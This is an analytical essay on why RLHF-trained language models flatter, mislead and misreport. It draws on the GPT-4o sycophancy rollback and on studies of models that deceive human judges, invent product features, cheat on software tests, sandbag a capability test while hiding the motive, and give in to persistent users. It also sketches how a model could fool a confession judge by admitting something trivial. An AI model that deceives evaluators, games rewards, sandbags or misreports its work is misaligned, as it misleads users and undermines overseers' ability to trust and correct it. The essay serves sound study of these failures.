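The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT's users give its answers. OpenAI already combined several signals, which covered questions such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

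OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but made-up numbers show how an extra signal can change which answer wins. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on expected thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs have weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

$$\text{frank: } 8(1-w)+4w = 8-4w, \qquad \text{flattering: } 6(1-w)+9w = 6+3w$$

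The frank answer scores higher overall as long as $w$ is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

OpenAI said that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

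Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impression and launched the update.

By Sunday OpenAI had changed its mind about the update. Late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when user tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers and to users' long-term satisfaction.

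The incident is limited evidence about whether training on approval makes a model less truthful. Neither account reports how often the model said anything false, and much flattery is too vague to be true or false. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Experiments that isolate the effect of the reward are more informative.

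### More convincing, but hardly more correct

Training on human judgements might make a model's answers better, or only make them look better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge the answers of two small language models before and after this training.

One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test in a standard collection, with about 34 tests per problem. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two reward models, a specialised one on people's judgements of such arguments and a general one on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train one for the programming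 task, so they imitated a hurried checker by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew the programming language and had ten minutes per question. They judged answers to 250 questions for each task and earned more for correct verdicts. "Approval" in this experiment therefore meant thinking that an answer was correct, not enjoying it.

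| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to a change in which questions it got wrong. After training with the specialised reward, the judges were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on the reading task, which is worse than chance.

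The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more. But these programs were harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In the reading task, the model had already invented evidence for wrong answers before training. After training, the invented evidence was more plausible, and in one case it included made-up statistics that persuaded a judge.

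Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, using the same general method. Correctness went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the judges approved far fewer wrong answers than after training on imitated judgements. In the reading task, this was partly because the reward covered only the choice of answer, so the model never learned to explain itself well. The comparison suggests that the models trained on imitated judgements learned to mislead people because of their reward, rather than because of reinforcement learning in general.

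This doesn't show that those models were lying, because a model might sincerely get a question wrong and argue better for its answer. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on their own model.

### Frankfurt's idea of bullshit

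In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word for speech by someone who cares only about its effect on the audience, not about whether it is true. Such speech isn't honest, but it isn't quite lying either, because a liar has to keep track of what he takes to be the truth in order to hide it.

A car dealer who calls a gearbox sound when he knows it is failing is lying. If he calls it sound without having looked at it, he is bullshitting, even if the gearbox happens to be fine. Frankfurt's idea of bullshit only makes sense if truth is something other than having the desired effect. If a statement were true whenever it led to a sale, the dealer who never looked would be telling the truth every time he sold a car.

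Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the idea into a measurement. For each statement, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model gives to its being true, and record whether the model claims that it is true ($y=1$) or false ($y=0$). Their "Bullshit Index" is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a dealer thinks that two of his cars are probably sound ($p=0.9$) and two probably aren't ($p=0.1$). If he says exactly what he thinks, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If he always says the opposite, the correlation is −1 and the index is again 0, because his lies depend on his beliefs just as closely as honest statements would. If he calls one car of each kind sound, because those are the two that customers have asked about, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1.

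Liang and colleagues tested two small models in an imaginary shop, before and after RLHF that aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. A customer saw only the prices of three products and asked about a feature, such as whether a television had an OLED screen. The model had a list of each product's features. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether the list marked the feature as present, marked it as absent, or had no entry for it.

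Training had a large effect on one of the models, Llama-3-8b. When the product lacked the feature, the model claimed otherwise 11.8 per cent of the time before training and 67.9 per cent afterwards. When the list had no entry for the feature, the rate at which the model claimed the product had it rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. In one example with the other model, the list gave no screen type for two of the televisions. The model said so before training, but afterwards it said that they "could potentially deliver" the deeper blacks and brighter colours that a buyer would expect from OLED.

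To estimate what the models believed, the researchers asked them multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability they gave to each answer. The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly become less committed to reporting what they knew, rather than confused about the products.

But a multiple-choice answer is also part of the model's output, and the model had been given a list of the relevant facts. The result shows that the model could still answer correctly when asked in another way, and many philosophers would require more than that for belief. After training, the model was also not completely indifferent to whether the product had the feature. If it had been, it would have claimed the feature equally often in all three conditions, but it did so 97.8 per cent of the time when the product had the feature and 67.9 per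 cent when it didn't.

Training also increased paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. Paltering became 57.8 per cent more common in the shop, and the estimated harm of each instance to the customer nearly doubled. A system that palters can count as truthful and honest by Evans and colleagues' definitions. These counts are less reliable than the index because another language model did the labelling, and the people Liang and colleagues asked to label examples agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance.

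### Is the fault structural?

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, November 2025), a philosophical paper, goes further than these experiments and argues that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF. For example, when asked when a package will arrive, a model with no access to shipping records says three to five business days. Raters tend to prefer a full and confident answer to "I don't know", so training teaches models to sound as if they know. DeVilling writes that "truth carries no gradient" in such training, meaning that making an answer truer doesn't in itself increase the reward.

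But truth can still affect the reward, because raters favour correct answers on average. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, people's verdicts correlated with whether the program was correct at 0.49, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. OpenAI similarly says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The verdicts correlated more strongly, at 0.59, with whether the program passed the two easiest tests, and different people's verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. The judges evidently shared some habits of checking that didn't depend on whether the program was right. A model can learn these habits, and according to Friedl and colleagues' theorem about predictable mistakes, a model that exploits them then gets the highest reward.

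DeVilling's description doesn't fit GPT-4o very well either. OpenAI considered the correctness of answers, among other things, when choosing its reward signals, and it says the earlier balance of signals had kept sycophancy under control. In the business-plan example, whether the flattering answer gets the higher reward depends entirely on how much weight the developers give to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

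It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most earlier evidence was observational and didn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. Wen and colleagues' results with models trained on correctness suggest that the reward is the cause. But Liang and colleagues' model invented features a fifth of the time before any training on satisfaction, so some fabrication must have another source. DeVilling doesn't compare models before and after RLHF, and describes the paper as conceptual, with no new measurements.

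The evidence does support a weaker claim. When raters prefer a false answer to a true one, a reward based only on their ratings will favour the false one. Whether the model ends up indifferent to truth depends on how often that happens and on what else its developers reward.

DeVilling proposes rewarding models for being only as confident as their evidence allows, and expresses this as a ratio:

$$\Phi = \frac{\text{expected confidence of the wording}}{\text{expected support from evidence}}$$

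The goal is a ratio near 1. The answer about the package has a very high ratio because it sounds certain but has no basis. DeVilling usefully distinguishes this ratio from calibration, which means being right 60 per cent of the time when one is 60 per cent confident. A model could be perfectly calibrated internally and still state every answer as a certainty. DeVilling acknowledges, however, that nobody yet has a good way to measure the ratio's denominator. If human raters judged it, invented statistics could fool them, as they fooled one of Wen and colleagues' judges.

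Developers have tried to train sycophancy away. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* lists several methods, including fine-tuning on artificial examples. OpenAI added a reward signal to discourage sycophancy when it trained GPT-5, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which cites the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with the model. Developers can therefore use the same kind of training to discourage sycophancy as well as to encourage it, though this doesn't show how well the training works.

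### Twenty-five rounds of disagreement

Newer models still often give in if a user keeps pushing. The most recent measurements come from *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which had a language model play a mistaken user who never concedes. The simulated user argued with each tested model for up to 25 turns and had to find a new argument every time.

Half of the 200 conversations with each model began with a question that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. The rest began with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. Tang and colleagues said a model had collapsed if it asserted the false claim or the stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. They also counted questions about false facts that the model got wrong from the start, which were 2 to 8 per cent of the total.

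| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

These percentages don't describe ordinary conversations, since few people argue about traffic lights 25 times in a row. They also depend on the opponent. When the researchers used fixed scripts instead, DeepSeek's collapse rate within five turns fell from 50 per cent to 20. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own score, although a human checker agreed with 88 per cent of the verdicts sampled. The researchers didn't test GPT-4o, so the table can't show whether models have improved since April 2025.

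Every model resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because developers explicitly train models not to endorse stereotypes, but don't train them to defend a fact against someone who keeps denying it. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the view that sycophancy depends on what developers choose to reward.

The study also helps with the question of belief. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers could read the reasoning in cases where a model collapsed. Among the commercial models, the reasoning still included the correct position in 50 to 87 per cent of these cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek described agreement as a lie in its reasoning and planned to add a correction, but left it out of the reply.

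This is the same split that Liang and colleagues found, but in much more capable models. The evidence is only suggestive, because a model may mention a position in its reasoning without holding it. Tang and colleagues also found that emotional appeals weakened the model's position 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for appeals to logic. One might expect logical appeals to work better than emotional ones if the models were changing their minds. But the logical appeals were mostly fallacies, and the simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already weakening.

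Tang and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm made them more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the users expressed emotion. A developer could therefore produce some sycophancy just by aiming for a friendly personality, even without training on approval.

### Approval in the long run

These results support part of step 4, since Wen and colleagues show that training on approval can reward false answers even when the judges are trying hard to be accurate. But the claim that training for honesty rewards whatever people approve of is too broad. OpenAI didn't add the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to make GPT-4o honest, and they were only one of several training signals.

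The results also don't depend on step 1. If the judges' approval made an answer right, they could never have approved a wrong one, and the engineer who checked code could never have mislabelled any. Someone who held that view would also struggle to say what was wrong with GPT-4o on the day OpenAI released the update, because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

A follower of James has a better reply: three minutes with a reading passage is too short to count as the long run. In its first explanation, OpenAI similarly blamed short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The reply is reasonable for the April update, which OpenAI judged a failure within days. It also works for the television case, because a buyer who wanted OLED may well change their rating after seeing the screen, and researchers have tried collecting ratings then.

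But some people never find out that they were told something false. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether her father would have lived if she had called the doctor a day earlier. His medical records suggest that he would have, but the system, which has read them, tells her that nothing could have saved him. She is grateful for the rest of her life and never looks at the records. A system trained on long-term satisfaction like hers would learn to tell the next person the same thing.

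James could reply that a doctor who read the records would disagree, so the belief wouldn't survive all further experience. That is a good reply, but it relies on the records and the doctor rather than on the woman's satisfaction. A company that measured only its users' satisfaction would never find the mistake, however many years it kept measuring.

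## Training on outcomes instead of approval

A company could evaluate a chatbot's answers by what happens after people act on them, instead of asking only whether people are satisfied. Shoppers would rate advice on buying a television after it arrived, and patients would rate medical advice once they knew what was wrong with them. This is close to William James's test of what proves useful in the long run, and it removes the most obvious reward for flattery. Whether it rewards honesty depends on the penalty for mistakes.

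### A mole with a 10 per cent chance of being malignant

Suppose a man sends an AI system a photograph of a mole, and the system concludes that the mole has a 10 per cent chance of being malignant. It can tell him the mole is benign, or give him the odds and advise him to see a doctor. If he rates the answer immediately, he gives the reassurance a 9 and the candid answer a 6.

Now suppose he waits for the outcome. If the mole was benign, he still gives the reassurance 9. If it was malignant, he has missed a cancer, and he gives it −40. The reassurance then averages

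$$0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times (-40) = 4.1$$

The candid answer earns 6 either way, because the doctor finds any cancer in time, so candour wins. But perhaps this kind of cancer grows slowly and is easy to treat a year later, and the man would rate a missed one only −10. The average is then

$$0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 7.1$$

and reassurance wins. The two answers tie when a missed cancer scores −21. The system believes the same thing about the mole in both cases, and only the cost of being wrong has changed. Anyone who equated truth with usefulness would have to let the treatability of the cancer affect whether it is true that the mole is benign.

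The reassuring answer hides a doubt that the man would certainly want to know about, but it isn't an outright lie. It is probably true, and Friedl and colleagues would count it as honest because they let an honest system state its best guess.

Outcomes can also reward exaggeration. Suppose only seven in ten people who hear the candid answer go to a doctor, so that 3 per cent of them miss a cancer. With a missed cancer at −40, the candid answer averages $0.97 \times 6 + 0.03 \times (-40) = 4.62$. If the system says that the mole is almost certainly cancer, everybody goes, and they rate the answer 5 because it frightened them. The exaggeration scores higher because it prevents missed cancers, much as teaching people that every gun is loaded prevents accidents.

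### An experiment with delayed ratings

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested delayed ratings in an imaginary shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where the customer had to ask the chatbot about the products. It also tested them on advice about restaurants and online courses. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy, and compared two of the chatbot's conversations, either immediately or after learning something about how the purchase had turned out. Each task had 11,000 such comparisons.

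The researchers also measured how well the customer had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the lowest available price for that feature divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,000 would score about 0.67.

For one small model, Llama-2-7b, training on immediate ratings raised simulated satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customer's real score fell to −0.71. After training on delayed ratings, simulated satisfaction was 0.41 and the real score was 0.18.

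They then recruited 200 people to shop with another model, Llama-3-8b, in ten scenarios. Half used a version trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used a version trained on delayed ratings. Everyone rated the chatbot twice, and the buyers learned whether their product met the requirement before they gave the second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
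|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are nearly equal, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot trained on delayed ratings, the first rating correlated with how well they had done, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

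The simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so that the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by sounding confident. A poor simulator could still produce inaccurate outcomes, but even when the researchers used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, the real score was 0.12.

A shop is a favourable setting for this method, though. The relevant fact is simple, buyers discover it at once, and the researchers decided in advance to weigh the harm of a wrong purchase equally with the benefit of a perfect one. Shoppers who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so if the chatbot had wrongly told one of them that no television had the feature, the rating would not have exposed the mistake.

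Waiting longer helps only if late harm still counts. Liang and colleagues prove that after $N$ further periods, the error in comparing two ways of answering is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one period, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the weight of each period relative to the one before. The error shrinks as $N$ grows, but it does so because distant consequences carry little weight. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 per month, a cancer that comes to light after ten years counts for about 30 per cent of what it would count for today. The rating of −40 becomes about −12, reassurance averages 6.9, and candour loses again. Anyone who trains on outcomes has to choose a length for the long run, which James left open, and that choice can decide which answer wins.

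### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Developers can avoid some of these choices by marking each answer against a known fact, regardless of how anyone feels about the outcome. In the simplest scheme, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. Flattery doesn't raise the score, but guessing can, because a guess is sometimes right.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a simple scoring scheme to explain why models hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state plausible falsehoods. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so guessing still scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.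 In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, so guessing beats "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above 0.

Models already make things up after the first stage of training, in which they learn only to predict text, so marking isn't the only cause. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This may be part of why the shop chatbot in *Machine Bullshit* was inventing features before anyone trained it on satisfaction.

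Later training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), criticizes the use of accuracy as a headline measure for the same reason.

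OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer 52 per cent. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but the newer one would score higher if the test deducted even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer.

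How large should the penalty be? Suppose a wrong answer costs $k$ points. Answering then beats "I don't know" when

$$p - (1-p)k > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence $t$, set $k/(1+k)$ equal to $t$ and solve for $k$:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50 per cent requires a penalty of 1 point, 75 per cent a penalty of 3, and 90 per cent a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, so that the model can use it to decide whether to answer. Readers could then learn something from an answer about the model's confidence as well as about the subject.

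The system is 90 per cent confident that the man's mole is benign. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, and the system scores $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$ on average by calling the mole benign. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the penalty is 19, the average falls to −1, and the system should say "I don't know". Somebody therefore still has to choose the penalty. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical because the harm differs between problems and users.

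The higher threshold also discards information. A mole with a 40 per cent chance of being malignant would get the same "I don't know" as one with a 10 per cent chance, although the first is much more urgent.

### Rewarding the stated probability

The system could report the probability itself. In 1950 Glenn Brier published a score for weather forecasts that makes this the best policy. The penalty is the squared distance from the truth, as in the earlier example of someone's confidence about rain. If the system states a probability of $q$ for cancer and its actual probability is $p$, it expects a penalty of

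$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the system reports, so the system can lower its expected penalty only by reducing the squared term, which is smallest when $q = p$. For the mole, the expected penalty is 0.09 for reporting 10 per cent, 0.10 for reporting 0 per cent and 0.25 for reporting 50 per cent.

A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The formula doesn't include how bad a missed cancer is, so rating it −10 or −40 makes no difference. The man and his doctor can consider the stakes afterwards. With a 10 per cent chance of cancer, an appointment is worth making if missing a cancer would be more than ten times as bad as a wasted visit.

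Building the stakes into the score for safety can reward a system for exaggerating risk. Suppose the mole has a 10 per cent chance of being malignant, and developers multiply the penalty by 4 whenever it turns out to be. The system then minimises its expected penalty, $0.4(1-q)^2 + 0.9q^2$, by reporting $q = 0.4/1.3$, or about 31 per cent, which is roughly three times the actual risk.

Another natural-looking score, the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, also fails. Reporting 10 per cent would have an expected penalty of 0.18, while reporting 0 per cent would have one of only 0.10. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), two recent methods for training models to state their confidence use rewards that are not proper. Such rewards don't necessarily encourage a model to report the right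 confidence.

Proper scores have an unusually close connection with honesty. Suppose the system has misread the photograph and believes the risk is 10 per cent when it is really 30 per cent. It still expects the lowest penalty if it reports 10 per cent. Over many moles it will do worse than a system with better beliefs, so training also pushes it towards accuracy. Step 4 of the argument about honest AI fails here, because neither the man's approval nor the usefulness of the answer affects the reward.

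Training on outcomes gives a system little incentive to distinguish small probabilities from zero. Reporting a one-in-a-thousand risk as 0 adds only one millionth to the expected penalty, so training might hardly correct a system that ignores rare disasters.

### Results from training on such scores

A language model also chooses which answer to give, and this creates a loophole. If the only reward is for accurate confidence, the model can say that the mole is a raisin, state a confidence of 0 per cent, and avoid any penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model honestly reports $p$, it expects

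$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

"Benign" then scores 0.81 on average, "malignant" scores 0.01, and the raisin answer scores 0, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its actual confidence.

This doesn't work with every proper score. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, penalises a report by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the model's best answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right, an honest report has an expected penalty of about 0.69. Adding the expected reward of half a point for correctness gives a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, which is better.

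Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from many questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is 90 per cent and its answers are right 60 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.30.

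| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Prompting the model trained on right-or-wrong marks to think about its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

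The last column, for unfamiliar tasks, is less encouraging. Right-or-wrong training made calibration worse than it was before, and although the Brier score helped, a gap of 0.21 is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. And good calibration doesn't prove that the model reports a belief, since it might have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

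Later researchers have continued this approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's stated confidence in both its reasoning and its prediction. *SanSi* (2026) compares a Brier-type reward with ordinary supervised training in three repeated runs of a decision model. Accuracy was about the same, and the Brier-type reward gave lower calibration error in every run, though the difference in the first was small (0.093 against 0.099).

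### A test result is still a verdict

All of these scores depend on somebody deciding what the outcome was. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Programs can score such tasks without asking anyone's opinion. But the model cheated on some of them, at a higher rate than METR had detected in any other public model with the same set-up.

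Counting the cheating as failure, which is METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. METR called none of these figures robust.

The model's work was the same in all three calculations. Someone who held that completing a task just means passing its test would have to accept the highest figure. METR could reject it because a model can pass the test without doing the task. But the lowest figure could also be wrong, since the model might have been able to do some of the tasks properly. If developers used such scores as a reward and missed the cheating, they would be training the model to cheat.

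The same difficulty arises with the mole, even without any cheating. Suppose a pathologist examines it under a microscope and misses one cancer in five. Of 100 moles like the man's, 10 are malignant but she reports only 8. A system trained on her reports with the Brier score does best by stating 8 per cent, the chance that she will report cancer. The engineer's random slips in labelling code did no harm, but even random mistakes distort a stated probability if they all go in the same direction.

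The system's answer can also determine whether anyone checks it. If the answer is 0 per cent, the man may never have the mole examined. If developers then record the mole as benign, the system will get a perfect score, while the honest answer of 10 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.09. Developers could prevent this by examining a random sample of moles, regardless of the system's answers, and scoring only the answers about those moles. This would not work for the woman who asked whether her father would have lived if she had called the doctor a day earlier, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

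## OpenAI's confessions and the separate reward for honesty

A model often has information about how it passed a test that the result doesn't show. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025 by Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a way to reward models for disclosing it. After answering, the model writes a second text, called a confession, about whether it did what it was asked. The confession has its own reward, which depends only on its honesty. If the model cheated and admits this, it keeps any reward its answer received and also gets credit for the admission.

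### What happens after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure, which the researchers tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and so on.
2. A message from the developers asks for a confession.
3. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, judges whether it followed each, and notes anything it was unsure about.
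4. A separate reward model, the judge, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
5. Training applies that score to the confession alone.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, adds that the judge sees the request, the answer and the confession, but is not told whether the model complied. If developers knew that, they could penalise the violation directly.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had difficulty counting words exactly, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader who didn't count. In its confession, it listed the instruction, mentioned the labels and reported that it had not complied.

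### How often the model owned up

The researchers tested the model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed in kind from those it was trained on. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so it doesn't show how often the model failed to confess when it misbehaved. That rate would be about 9 per cent if the model had misbehaved in half the cases, and 44 per cent if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them.

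*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports a more useful figure. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. The item also gives a breakdown for the five evaluations that tested for hallucination:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The model therefore admitted about 93 per cent of its hallucinations, but it also confessed falsely after about a fifth of its sound answers. These shares are approximate because the four figures add up to only 95.3 per cent. A false confession is less dangerous than a false denial, but anyone who relied on the confessions would have discarded many correct answers.

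OpenAI says that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If so, they were honest mistakes. But checking this requires knowing what the model believed, and a well-disguised lie would look much the same from outside.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became much more likely to state that it had broken an instruction. Before the training, it had often said it was unsure.

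On one test, however, full confessions became rarer after training. The test told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent, which gave it a motive to sandbag, or get questions wrong on purpose. In most of the failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. They are still troubling, because the motive distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary error, and a judge can check a wrong answer far more easily than a motive.

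### Why the truth might be easier to tell

The judge can make mistakes, so the model might learn to fool it in the confession too. Barak and colleagues think honesty will usually be the easiest way to score well there. They imagine a programming task on which a real solution has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader, so the trick is more likely to earn reward. Once the model has used the trick, describing it is easy, and a judge told where to look can quickly confirm the description.

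Write $h$ for the probability that the judge accepts an honest admission and $d$ for the probability that it accepts a false denial. If acceptance earns the same reward either way, honesty scores better on average when

$$h > d$$

So even if the judge would accept a false denial half the time, the model earns more reward on average by confessing, as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time.

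An experiment with the word-count tasks supports this. The researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. During training, the model learned to trick the judge with labels like "(12)", and the judge caught fewer of the failures in its answers. Meanwhile, the model confessed to more of its failures, until it admitted nearly all of them. The weak judge couldn't reliably count every sentence in a letter, but it could confirm that one particular sentence was too short.

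Word counts are a favourable case, since anyone can check the fault once the model points it out. Now suppose a model makes a hospital's software faster by removing a check on drug doses that matters only for a few patients. The judge would accept a claim of full compliance 99 per cent of the time, because the change is hard to notice. An honest explanation is long and technical, and the judge misunderstands and rejects it 5 per cent of the time. Then

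$$h = 0.95 < d = 0.99$$

and the false denial scores better. The model could even make the denial more credible by admitting to something trivial, such as a badly named variable. A judge that had noticed only the variable would consider the confession complete.

In such a case, the highest reward goes to an evaluation simulator, which reports whatever the judge will believe. Developers could reduce $d$ by planting faults and checking whether the model reports them. Someone would still have to show that a model trained this way also reports faults that nobody planted.

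### What separating the rewards achieves

Suppose a cheating answer earns 10 points if nobody notices the cheating and nothing if somebody does, while an honest report earns 1 point. With a single combined reward, a model that hides the cheating gets at least 10 points and a model that admits it gets 1. With separate rewards, the model keeps the 10 points whether or not it admits the cheating, and only the 1 point depends on the report, so the reward for the answer no longer gives it a reason to lie.

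This is as if the car dealer could admit after the sale that the gearbox was failing and still keep the money. He would lose nothing by being honest, but he would have just as much reason to sell bad cars. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

The separation also applies only to rewards during training. Developers want confessions so that they can find and correct faults, and a system that wanted to keep its current goals, like the hospital's scheduling system, would risk losing them by confessing.

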